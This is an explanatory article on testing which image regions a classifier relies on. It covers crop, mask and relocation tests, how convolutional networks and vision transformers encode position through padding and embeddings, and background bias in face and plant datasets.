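# Testing Which Parts of an Image a Classifier Relies On: Cropping, Blanking, Mirroring and Reordering

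## What it means for a classifier to rely on part of an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog, truck or plane. Developers collect labelled pictures, the training set, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes out the rules for telling the labels apart. Then they count how often the program gives the right label on a separate test set. A high count means the classifier has some rule that works on pictures of this kind, but it doesn't show what that rule is.

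Sometimes a classifier learns a bad rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Since pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone. A researcher who suspects a problem like this can crop the scan down to the corner with the token, or blank that corner out, and see how the classifier's answer changes. Both are examples of a region test, which is any experiment that alters, removes, isolates or moves part of an image to learn whether a classifier relies on that part.

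### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 1.44 million in total. The simplest classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying every number by a weight for that class and adding up the results. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a four-pixel picture, with values 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. The cat score is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2, plus a constant of 1.1, which comes to −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is about 61, so the classifier labels the picture "dog". The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the winning class is the model's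 confidence.

Every weight in this example belongs to one place in the picture. If the dog moves by one pixel, all the weights multiply different numbers, and the score can change completely. Neural networks stack many layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The two designs that have dominated image classification handle position differently.

A convolutional network uses small filters. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours and so has 75 weights. The network slides the filter across a 32 by 32 picture and computes one weighted sum at each stop, which yields a 28 by 28 grid called the activation map. Because the weights stay the same at every stop, shifting an object in the picture shifts its trace in the map without otherwise changing it, a property called translation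 equivariance. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones. With L layers of filters K pixels wide, each result depends on a patch of the picture 1 + L(K − 1) pixels across, so ten layers of 3 by 3 filters cover a patch only 21 pixels across. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for example by keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, so that later layers cover more of the picture. At the end, fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every input, turn the maps into class scores.

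*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. A picture of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 by 224 picture and 16-pixel patches. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix to get a token, which is a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest version. It adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each slot in the sequence, and puts an extra "classification token" in front. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, however far apart their patches are. A small network called the classification head computes the class scores from the final state of the classification token. Convolutional networks have the adjacency of pixels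 built into every layer, while a vision transformer has almost none of this structure built in and must learn from data which patches are next to each other. Both designs can end up encoding where something is in the frame, though they do so in different ways.

### Stars and moons

In a toy example that isolates the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network of three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer predicted class.

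At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by location. All three rules give the same answers on pictures from the same source, so testing on more of them can't tell the rules apart. Altering the pictures helps because randomizing object sizes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving the objects makes the location rule fail. The score of one half is what a pure location rule would get when position no longer predicts the class. If the researchers had swapped the quarters instead, that rule would have been wrong every time.

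The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, points out that location and shape were both valid solutions under the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, as people would. Location is also easy to compute here. A rule that adds up the brightness in two quarters of the picture and subtracts the brightness in the other two would separate the training pictures without recognizing a star. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network would avoid this particular shortcut by design, but that claim needs some qualification when information about position enters such networks in other ways.

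A spatial shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from a particular place in the image, or from an object's position, instead of from the intended object. The X-ray token is an example of relying on a particular place, and the stars and moons are an example of relying on an object's position.

### Four questions about a region

"The classifier relies on this region" is a loose statement, and people use it for answers to at least four different questions.

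**Does the region contain information about the label?** This question is about the dataset, so a researcher can answer it without examining any existing model. The corner of an X-ray contains information about pneumonia if the tokens differ between hospitals and the hospitals have different rates of the disease. A given classifier may still ignore the corner. In the toy example, shape was enough to distinguish stars from moons perfectly, but the network's collapse to guessing suggests that it could not use shape.

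**Is the region sufficient for this model?** Write f(x) for the label that the model f gives to the image x. Let m be a mask, a grid the size of the image with 1 at every pixel inside the region and 0 everywhere else. Let b be the fill, the values that take the place of missing pixels (black, say, or another picture), and let ⊙ stand for multiplying two grids entry by entry. The region is sufficient if the model gives the same label when everything else is gone:

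f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b) = f(x)

**Is the region necessary for this model?** It is if the label changes when the region alone is gone:

f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ b) ≠ f(x)

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both properties with a mask of this kind. With a black fill, b is zero and the first condition becomes f(m ⊙ x) = f(x). *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same product of mask and image. Kelly and Chockler also require the region to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it qualifies. This requirement matters when searching for the decisive pixels, but less when testing a region chosen in advance.

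In the four-pixel picture, if we keep only the top-right pixel and set the others to 0, "dog" wins with 303.5, so that pixel is sufficient. If we blank out only that pixel, "dog" still beats "cat" by 137.6 to 18.7, so it isn't necessary. A region is often sufficient but not necessary when the rest of the picture also contains cues. If we blank out every pixel, only the constants remain, and "dog" has the largest, 3.2. Because this classifier answers "dog" even to an empty picture, the sufficiency of the top-right pixel means very little. When the fully masked image already gets the original label, Kelly and Chockler's minimal sufficient region is the empty set. Anyone running a sufficiency test should therefore first check f(b), the classifier's output on the fully masked image.

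A region that is sufficient for a label can stop being sufficient as more of the picture is restored. Kelly and Chockler give an example from ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. It labels a small subset of the pixels in a certain photograph "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

The label can also stay the same when confidence changes greatly. ResNet50 labels another of Kelly and Chockler's photographs "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and gives the sufficient region on its own the same label with confidence 0.04. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) accounts for such changes with a graded definition. There f returns a number, such as the score for one class, and the researcher averages the outputs over many fills drawn from a reference distribution.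 A region is sufficient, to within a tolerance ε, if the average output with the region held fixed is within ε of f(x). It is necessary if replacing the region brings the average output within ε of the baseline, which is the average output when the researcher replaces the entire image. When Kelly and Chockler masked the decisive pixels of the washbasin, ResNet50's label changed to "toilet seat". This meets the label-change condition, but the graded condition is met only if the washbasin score came within ε of its baseline.

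Both formulas describe a single image. For a whole test set, researchers can report the share of images that meet the condition or measure accuracy on the altered images. These figures can differ because the condition uses f(x), the model's own answer, whether right or wrong, while accuracy compares answers with the true labels. Almost every region test also creates a distribution shift, which is a difference between test and training inputs that can change a model's behaviour by itself. For example, a masked picture looks unlike anything in the training set.

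**Does the model use the content of the region or its position?** The star-and-moon network shows why this is a separate question. If a researcher keeps only the patch containing the star, in its original place on the plain background, the picture doesn't change, so the patch is sufficient. If the researcher then paints over the object with the background colour, stars and moons leave the same empty frame, so the label has to change for at least one of the two classes. A network that recognised the objects would give the same results, so the researcher has to move the star to expose the rule.

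### Scores, baselines and error bars

Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. It means little without a baseline, and two are common. Uniform chance is the accuracy from guessing evenly among K classes, which is 1/K. The majority rate is the accuracy from always naming the most common class. The two are equal only when every class has the same number of images.

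A third measure, macro recall, avoids the problem of class sizes by counting each class equally. Recall is the share of one class that the classifier labels correctly, and macro recall is the average of these shares over all the classes. *Metrics and scoring*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, calls this measure "balanced accuracy". It notes that if a classifier beats chance only by exploiting unequal class sizes, its balanced accuracy drops to 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

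Test sets are finite, so every accuracy also has a margin of error. For an accuracy p on n independent images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out these formulas for tests of language models, but they apply to any test that marks answers right or wrong.

Suppose a two-class test set has 220 images of one class and 180 of the other, and a classifier that receives only a corner of each image gets 224 of the 400 right. Its accuracy is 56%, with a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44/400), or about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 51.1% to 60.9%. The interval excludes 50%, the accuracy expected from uniform guessing, but includes 55%, the accuracy of always choosing the larger class. The result therefore doesn't show that the corner helps predict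 the label. If the classifier got 210 of the 220 right and 14 of the 180, it mostly chose the larger class, and its macro recall is 51.6%.

Miller makes two further points that carry over to images. The formula assumes independent items, and related items break that assumption. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Several slices from one patient's scan, or frames from one video, pose the same risk. The other point works in the researcher's favour. Most region tests run the same images twice, before and after the change, and the comparison should then be paired, image by image. The standard error of the difference is

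√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. If accuracy on 400 images drops from 90% to 86%, the standard error of that drop is about 2.3 points when r is 0, and 1.5 points when r is 0.6. The same four-point drop is within the noise in one case and fairly clear in the other.

### The families of tests

In a keep-only test, a researcher shows the trained classifier only one region, often a small crop at a fixed place. A search tries many crops or sets of pixels for each image to find the best crop or the smallest sufficient region. In a removal test, the researcher blanks out or replaces one region and leaves the rest. A fresh-training test trains a new classifier on altered images, which measures the information they contain, not what an existing model uses. Mirror reversal flips the pixels left to right, and a related test turns the picture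 upside down. Order reversal feeds patches or pages to the model in the opposite order without changing their contents, either only at test time or, in a matched reversal, in both training and testing.

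## How a network can tell where something is in the frame

A convolutional network's filters respond to a star in the same way anywhere in the middle of a picture, but not at the edges. In a deep network, the influence of the edges can reach the whole frame. Geirhos and colleagues say a convolutional network would avoid the stars-and-moons shortcut by design, but their reasoning assumes that the filters respond to a star in the same way everywhere.

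### The edge of the picture

A 3 by 3 filter centred on a border pixel extends past the edge of the picture. Most networks handle this with zero padding, which surrounds the picture, and the maps that later layers work on, with a rim of zeros. Suppose every pixel of a blank picture and every weight of the filter is 1. The weighted sum is then 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides, where three of the nine weights fall on zeros, and 4 in the corners, where five do. So the first map already marks the border of a blank picture, and each further layer carries the difference one pixel inwards.

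An asymmetric filter can distinguish one side of the frame from the other. Take a row of five pixels and a filter with weights 0, 0 and 1, which copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour. A bright pixel at the right end, 0 0 0 0 1, gives 0 0 0 1 0. A bright pixel at the left end, 1 0 0 0 0, gives 0 0 0 0 0, because its copy would fall outside the row, where the layer computes no output. The largest output is therefore 1 when the bright pixel is at the right end and 0 when it is at the left end. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested this in two dimensions. They placed an identical patch in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a one-layer network with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and a final step that kept only the largest output. The network classified the patch's location perfectly.

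They then measured how far from the edge this works. They shrank photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, to 56 by 56 pixels and placed each in the top left or bottom right of a black square. They then added black borders of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50, could still tell the two locations apart with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 by 224 picture is more than 112 pixels from the edge, so this range covers the whole frame. Filters frozen after ordinary ImageNet training worked farther from the edge than random filters did.

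Their next experiment used pictures of a red block and a green block on black, labelled by which colour was on the left. Height also predicted the label in the training set, because the "red on the left" pairs were near the top and the "green on the left" pairs near the bottom. A four-layer network with zero padding scored 99.8% on test pictures with the same arrangement, and 8.4% when Kayhan and van Gemert swapped top and bottom. Without any padding, the scores were 100% and 0.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the low scores mean that the networks relied mostly on height rather than the order of the colours.

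Two other ways of treating the border eliminated the gap between the test sets. Circular padding, which fills the rim with pixels from the opposite side, gave 73.7% on both. Full convolution, which applies the filter wherever it overlaps the picture, even partly, gave 89.7% on both. In the row of five pixels, full convolution would add an output at each end, so the copy of the left-hand pixel would be kept.

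These networks learned tasks in which location was useful. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for location information in networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze two such networks, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small convolutional layer to turn their internal maps into the same image for every photograph, a ramp from dark at the left to bright at the right. The rank correlation between the layer's output and the ramp was 0.742 with VGG16's maps, 0.933 with ResNet-152's, and 0.012 when the layer worked directly from the pixels. With all-black images, the correlations for the two networks were still 0.751 and 0.987, so the location information can't have come from the content of the photographs. With maps from only the last of VGG16's five blocks, the correlation was 0.657, compared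 with 0.101 for the first. These results show that the maps contain location information, but not whether a classifier uses it.

When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.742 to 0.381. In the follow-up *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that a network cannot encode position without padding. This conflicts with the red and green blocks result, where the unpadded network relied on location most of all. The conclusion also calls for caution because VGG16 had learned its weights with padding in place, so removing it may have damaged the maps in other ways. In addition, an unpadded picture still has edges. Its corner pixel enters only one 3 by 3 sum, while an interior pixel enters nine, and a network trained without padding can learn to miss an object at one edge. Removing the padding is therefore not a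 reliable way to stop a classifier from using location.

### Blind spots

Padding can also make a network miss things. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light detector that found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, after the view had shifted slightly. They fed the detector an empty input and found lines in its internal maps, parallel to the borders and thicker in later layers. Near the top of the frame, these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". A light in that band got a detection score of 7%, but the same light scored high when the researchers shifted the whole scene up or down. Padding with mirrored border pixels instead of zeros made lights in the band detectable again.

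Alsallakh and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the image size. A row of 224 pixels with one zero at each end is 226 wide. A 3-wide filter that moves two places at a time makes 112 stops, and the last one covers places 223 to 225, so the filter covers the zero on the left but never the one on the right. ResNet and MobileNet, another common design, have five such layers, and their average filters were lopsided. With 225 pixels, the filter covers both zeros. When the researchers retrained five classifiers at that size, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points (ResNet-50 went from 75.65% to 76.01%). Gains this small could partly come from rerunning the training, though all five classifiers improved.

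In their follow-up, Islam and colleagues found that zero padding supplies more position information than reflected, replicated or circular padding, and that the border affects performance everywhere in the frame. Position information helps with tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene, where certain things are usually at the bottom, but not with recognising a texture. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) traced the effect to individual units that respond to the padding, and concluded that such units are likely present in the vast majority of models trained with fixed padding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) replaced the zeros with values extrapolated from the image, which slightly improved networks that sharpen images. It cautions that networks processing photographs of objects may need another source of location information once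 the clear signal at the edge is gone.

### What pooling keeps

Older convolutional networks flatten their last maps into a list and pass it to the fully connected layers. If a 2 by 2 map has weights 1, 0, 0 and −1, a single activation of 1 adds 1 to the score at the top left and subtracts 1 at the bottom right. These networks can learn location rules as easily as the stars-and-moons network. Many newer networks first apply global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average. The average is 0.25 in both cases, so pooling seems to remove the information about location.

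Position information can survive averaging if different filters specialise in different places. A filter that responds only to objects near the top left has a high average exactly when an object is there. Averaging discards where on the map the activation was, but the next layer still receives each filter's average as a separate input. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They put each picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a version of ResNet-18 to identify the cell from the averages alone. It was 100% accurate on 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 grids, even with reflected or replicated padding, so zero padding is not the only possible source of position information.

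Islam and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of the averages before the final layer in a comparison network. Accuracy at naming the cell dropped to 78.8% on the smallest grid and 21.4% on the largest, where guessing gives 2%. Shuffling reduced accuracy at recognising the object much less, to 73.6% from 82.6% on the smallest grid. They also trained networks to give similar averages for two different crops of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version, this raised how often ResNet-18 gave the same label after small random shifts from 70.1% to 85.6%, with no loss of accuracy.

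### Position codes in transformers

A vision transformer gets location information from position embeddings, so it doesn't depend on padding. Many recent models use rotary embeddings instead of learned ones. In self-attention, every token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token takes from the second. A rotary embedding rotates each vector by angles proportional to its patch's row and column. If the query rotates by 3θ and the key by 5θ, the product depends on position only through the difference, 2θ. Rotary embeddings therefore encode how far apart two patches are, but don't directly encode where either patch is in the frame.

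These models still recover position in the frame, again from the edge. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained simple readouts on the early layers of four rotary models. The readouts identified the row or column of border patches with 95–100% accuracy, against 14–56% for interior patches. In models with learned embeddings, they found about 20 internal features that each respond to a band of rows or columns. Swapping these features between patches of one image, so that each patch carried a false position, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than swapping them with the patch at the same position in another image.

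So these classifiers use position, but not necessarily as a spatial shortcut. A dog's ear is above its muzzle wherever the dog is in the frame, and scrambling positions destroys such relations as well as the dog's location.

It is easiest to see how a transformer gets from position codes to "left" and "right" in a very small one. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained an image network and a text network to match rows of ten pixels, two of which contained objects, to captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". In a one-layer version, they split the attention scores into parts that come from content, from position and from the two combined. In one part of the network, the combined term rose steadily from left to right, so the classification token took the most information from whichever object was further right. Setting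 these terms to zero reduced left-right accuracy to nearly 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

Full-size vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, seem to depend on the position code in a similar way. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored the column codes without changing any pixels. On 84–93% of left-right questions, three models then gave the answer they give for a flipped picture. Some of this is due to disruption, since a disrupted model can also give the flipped answer when there are only two to choose from. Shifting the codes by half the width also changed most answers.

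### Planting a cue at a fixed place

All these designs can represent location, but they may differ in how readily they use it as a shortcut. Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared them in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, using four standard sets of small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training picture, in a different place for each class. The square looks the same in every picture, so it reveals the class only through its location. They trained multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers, like the one for stars and moons), convolutional networks and vision transformers, and tested each on pictures with and without the square.

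Accuracy was nearly perfect with the square but fell a long way without it on all four datasets, most for the transformers and least for the convolutional networks. High learning rates (large adjustments of the weights at each training step) and longer training made the drop bigger. The results are in charts without exact figures, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

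*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a later version for the AAAI conference, adds transformers without position embeddings and a second cue, in which the brightness of a region depends on the class. Its abstract and results conflict on the new transformers. According to the abstract, they ignore the real content of the picture more than the other models do. In the results for the white square, they do much better than ordinary transformers and score close to convolutional networks. The results are more plausible for this cue, because a transformer without position embeddings receives an unordered set of patches and can locate the square only from its position within a patch and from what surrounds it. The abstract may refer to the brightness cue, which a transformer can use without position embeddings.

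Some of the lost accuracy may come from distribution shift, since every training picture had a square and a picture without one is unfamiliar, so the drop doesn't directly measure reliance. A more informative test would put the square where it appears for another class, as Kayhan and van Gemert did when they swapped top and bottom. A network that relies on location would then name the other class, whereas errors caused only by unfamiliar pictures would be scattered.

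### Moving the object

A relocation test moves an object to another part of the frame without altering the object itself. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) built the largest recent one, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, from ImageNet. They cut out the labelled object with its bounding box, filled the hole using an image-generation model, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from another picture chosen at random. The combinations of size, position and background make twelve groups of test pictures, all 224 pixels wide. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50, which scores 80.20% on the unaltered photographs, and for Hiera, a transformer that scores 84.48%.

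| Model | Object width (pixels) | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 72.43 | 70.22 | 55.85 | 55.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 | 62.19 | 56.80 | 23.37 | 24.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 56 | 45.79 | 36.74 | 11.83 | 6.78 |
| Hiera | 112 | 74.07 | 69.32 | 47.26 | 37.82 |
| Hiera | 56 | 49.45 | 34.34 | 4.61 | 1.31 |

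The worst results are for small objects in the corner of a random background, where ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 80.20% to 6.78%. Location accounts for little of that fall. When objects keep their own backgrounds, moving a small object from the centre to the corner lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 9 points, while shrinking a centred object from 112 pixels to 56 lowers it by nearly 27. For large objects on random backgrounds, moving the object to the corner makes almost no difference to ResNet-50's accuracy but lowers Hiera's by more than 9 points.

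In a harder version, Fatima and colleagues put dogs and turtles on backgrounds that classifiers strongly associate with other classes, such as the surroundings of a gondola or a geyser. ResNet-50 classified none of the small corner objects correctly. Common forms of data augmentation, in which developers randomly vary the training pictures, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.13% to 80.33%. But its accuracy on the main dataset's worst group, small corner objects with random backgrounds, fell from 7.03% to 4.49%.

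Vision-language models can use an object's height in the frame to judge its distance, since things further away appear higher up in most photographs. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sorted the depth questions of an existing benchmark by whether this rule gives the right answer. It gave the right answer for 80.9% of them and the wrong one for 10.7%, and in the rest the heights were too close to call. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with extra spatial training got 60.9% of the first group right and 24.0% of the second. Because photographs contain other depth cues, the researchers also rendered a tunnel in which two objects each stay at a fixed distance from the camera while moving around the floor, walls and ceiling, and the gap remained.

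Newer and stronger models also have a bias toward judging the lower object as nearer. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lose 10 to 22 points on photographs in which the lower object is farther away. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, could read the correct order from the internal representations even when the answer was wrong, so the models don't simply lack the information. However, *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) reports an average accuracy of only 52%, close to guessing, on pictures with a single depth cue, so a model that relies on height in an ordinary photograph may make little use of it when it is the only cue.

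The tunnel moves an object without changing its depth, but most relocation tests change several things at once. An object that moves from the centre to a corner gets new surroundings, and if its whole bounding box moves with it, it brings a rectangle of its old background and a visible seam. It also gets closer to the padding, which can distort the network's features for it. Padding artefacts were enough to hide lights near the top of the frame from the traffic-light detector, even if it hadn't learned that lights never appear there. The object often has to shrink to fit, too, and in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet shrinking it mattered more than moving it. Even the colour of an empty canvas matters. When Islam and colleagues placed small pictures on black or white canvases and asked a network to mark out the object, the network did better on the black ones.

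A researcher can easily control for some of this by cutting the object out and pasting it back where it was, which measures the damage from the editing alone, and by comparing places equally far from the edge, such as the four corners. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet uses only one corner, the top right, so it can't distinguish a weakness there from a weakness near any border. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve groups, a ResNet-50 scored 54.56% on small objects in the centre of random backgrounds and 54.45% on small objects in the corner. Nearness to the padding therefore doesn't prevent this design from recognising a small object in the corner, and the original model's 5-point deficit there is probably due more to its training pictures, in which the subject is rarely in a corner.

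## Testing a trained classifier on small fixed crops

In the most basic keep-only test, a researcher cuts the same small square out of every test picture (say, the 20 by 20 pixels in the top left corner), enlarges it to the network's input size, and counts how often the trained classifier still predicts the full picture's label. If the corner shows only soil or a wall, a classifier that relies on the object should be no more accurate than chance.

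A 20 by 20 square covers 0.8% of a 224 by 224 picture, so the test removes nearly all of the picture. Enlarging a corner square to fill the frame also removes its original position, which masking the rest of the picture would preserve. The test can therefore detect reliance on what a corner contains, such as the metal token on an X-ray, but not reliance on where an object is in the frame, as in the stars-and-moons network.

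### From faces to plants

The idea goes back to Shamir (2008), who asked in *Evaluation of Face Datasets* whether high scores on standard collections of face photographs came from the faces. Shamir cropped an area containing no face or hair from each photograph and tried to identify the person from that crop alone. The program computed 2,633 numerical features of each crop, such as texture and edge statistics, and compared them with those of labelled crops, giving more weight to the features that best separated the people. It was right 94% of the time on JAFFE and 99% on Yale B, collections of ten people each, where guessing would give 10%. On color FERET, with 994 people, it was right 13.5% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

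Some of these results are easy to explain. The corners from the ORL collection (79%) usually included some clothing, and the designers of the Essex collection (97%) deliberately gave each person a different background. The JAFFE strips look blank, though, and Shamir attributed the classifier's accuracy on them to artefacts of the photography. One suggested remedy was to take each picture of a person's face on a different day.

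Shamir also proposed a correction for published face-recognition scores:

P = C − (B − 1/N)

Here C is the accuracy on faces, B is the accuracy on background alone, and N is the number of people. On Yale B the correction subtracts 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so a system that recognised every face would score 11%. This is too harsh because it treats a face as unrecognised if the background would also have identified the person.

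Later studies applied the method to other kinds of pictures. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reviews several of them. In 2015, Model and Shamir tested object collections and found above-chance accuracy from small background areas in every one. In 2021, Dhar and Shamir used convolutional networks and got 30.75% accuracy on Kvasir, a set of endoscopy pictures, where guessing gives 12.5%. The effect tends to be strongest for pictures taken in controlled settings. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), it was strongest on COIL-20, a set of pictures of twenty objects photographed on a turntable.

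In most of this work, the classifier was trained on the crops themselves, so these experiments don't test a classifier trained on whole pictures.

### Eight plant datasets

In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) changed the design to test trained models. They used eight public datasets: four of leaf diseases (PlantVillage, PlantDoc, Cassava and Sugarcane), three of weeds (DeepWeeds, WeedCrop and OpenSprayer), and one of flowers (Oxford 102). On each dataset they trained four convolutional networks, ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16, starting from ImageNet weights. They also mention an application to astronomical images by Dhar and Shamir.

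The researchers trained the networks only on whole pictures, making at most ten passes through 70% of each dataset. They used another 10% to decide when to stop training and the remaining 20% for testing. They cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels from each test picture, one at each corner and one in the centre. They then enlarged the patches and ran the networks on them without retraining.

This gives 20 accuracies per dataset, one for each combination of network and location. Dalal and colleagues averaged them to get Ā and defined the margin above chance as

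Δ = 100 × (Ā − 1/K)

where K is the number of classes and Δ is in percentage points. They preferred a difference to a ratio because, with many classes, a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the accuracy but adds only one point. They called a margin of 10 points or more "high" contextual bias, 3 to 10 "moderate", and less than 3 "low". These cut-offs are only meant to organise the results for this set of datasets.

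| Dataset | Classes | Uniform chance (%) | Whole pictures (%) | Patches, mean (%) | Patches, range (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 85.6–92.4 | 41.1 |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 51.3–55.0 | 40.6 |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 | 58.4–80.6 | 20.2 |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 33.6 | 16.0–55.8 | 13.6 |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1 | 77.5 | 16.9 | 11.4–22.8 | 7.8 |
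| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7 | 87.5 | 12.9 | 9.1–19.1 | 6.2 |
| Oxford 102 | 102 | 0.98 | 86.2 | 1.7 | 0.6–3.9 | 0.7 |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 | 2.0–7.1 | 0.03 |

WeedCrop's networks seem to lose only about one point when they get a tiny patch instead of the whole picture, and patches beat uniform chance on six of the eight datasets. Uniform chance is a fair baseline only when the classes are equally large, so Dalal and colleagues ran two more checks on the four datasets with high margins. They computed macro-averaged scores, and they repeated the test after randomly discarding pictures until every class was the size of the smallest one.

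### How DeepWeeds got a 40-point margin

DeepWeeds has nine labels: eight weed species and "Negatives", for pictures that contain none of them. Olsen, Konovalov and colleagues, who collected the pictures in northern Australia, report in *DeepWeeds* (2018) that 9,106 of the 17,509 are Negatives. A program that always answered "Negatives" would therefore score 52.0%. Accuracy on the patches averaged 51.7%. With about 3,500 test pictures, the standard error is 0.8 points, so the two scores are not detectably different.

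The margin formula gives this blind program 100 × (0.520 − 0.111) = 40.9 points, slightly above the margin for the patches. Its macro recall would be 11.1%, because it gets every Negative right and every weed wrong. Dalal and colleagues found that macro recall on the patches was close to the 11.2% they got from random labels. When they balanced the classes, accuracy also fell to about one in nine. The best of the 20 combinations scored 55.0% on the unbalanced set, so one network may have picked up a little information at one location, but far less than 40 points' worth.

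A patch of bare soil contains no weed, so a classifier that relied entirely on the weeds should label it "Negatives", which is one of the classes in this dataset, and would score 52%. Dalal and colleagues assume that such a classifier would score close to uniform chance on background patches, which isn't true for a dataset with a "none of these" class.

The balanced result also doesn't rule out that the networks use the background to identify species. Species and site are closely linked in DeepWeeds. Of the 1,074 pictures of siam weed, 1,072 come from one site, Black River, and all 1,031 pictures of parkinsonia come from another, Cluden. A network could therefore narrow down the species by recognising the local soil. To counter this, Olsen and colleagues collected about as many Negatives as weed pictures at each site, and Negatives are the largest class at all eight sites. Even if a network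 recognised the site perfectly from a patch, its best single guess would still be "Negatives". Balancing the test pictures doesn't change the network's answers, so a test that counts only final labels would miss that the network had recognised the site. A better test would compare the scores of the eight weed classes with one another, for example to see whether siam weed scores higher on patches from Black River than on patches from elsewhere.

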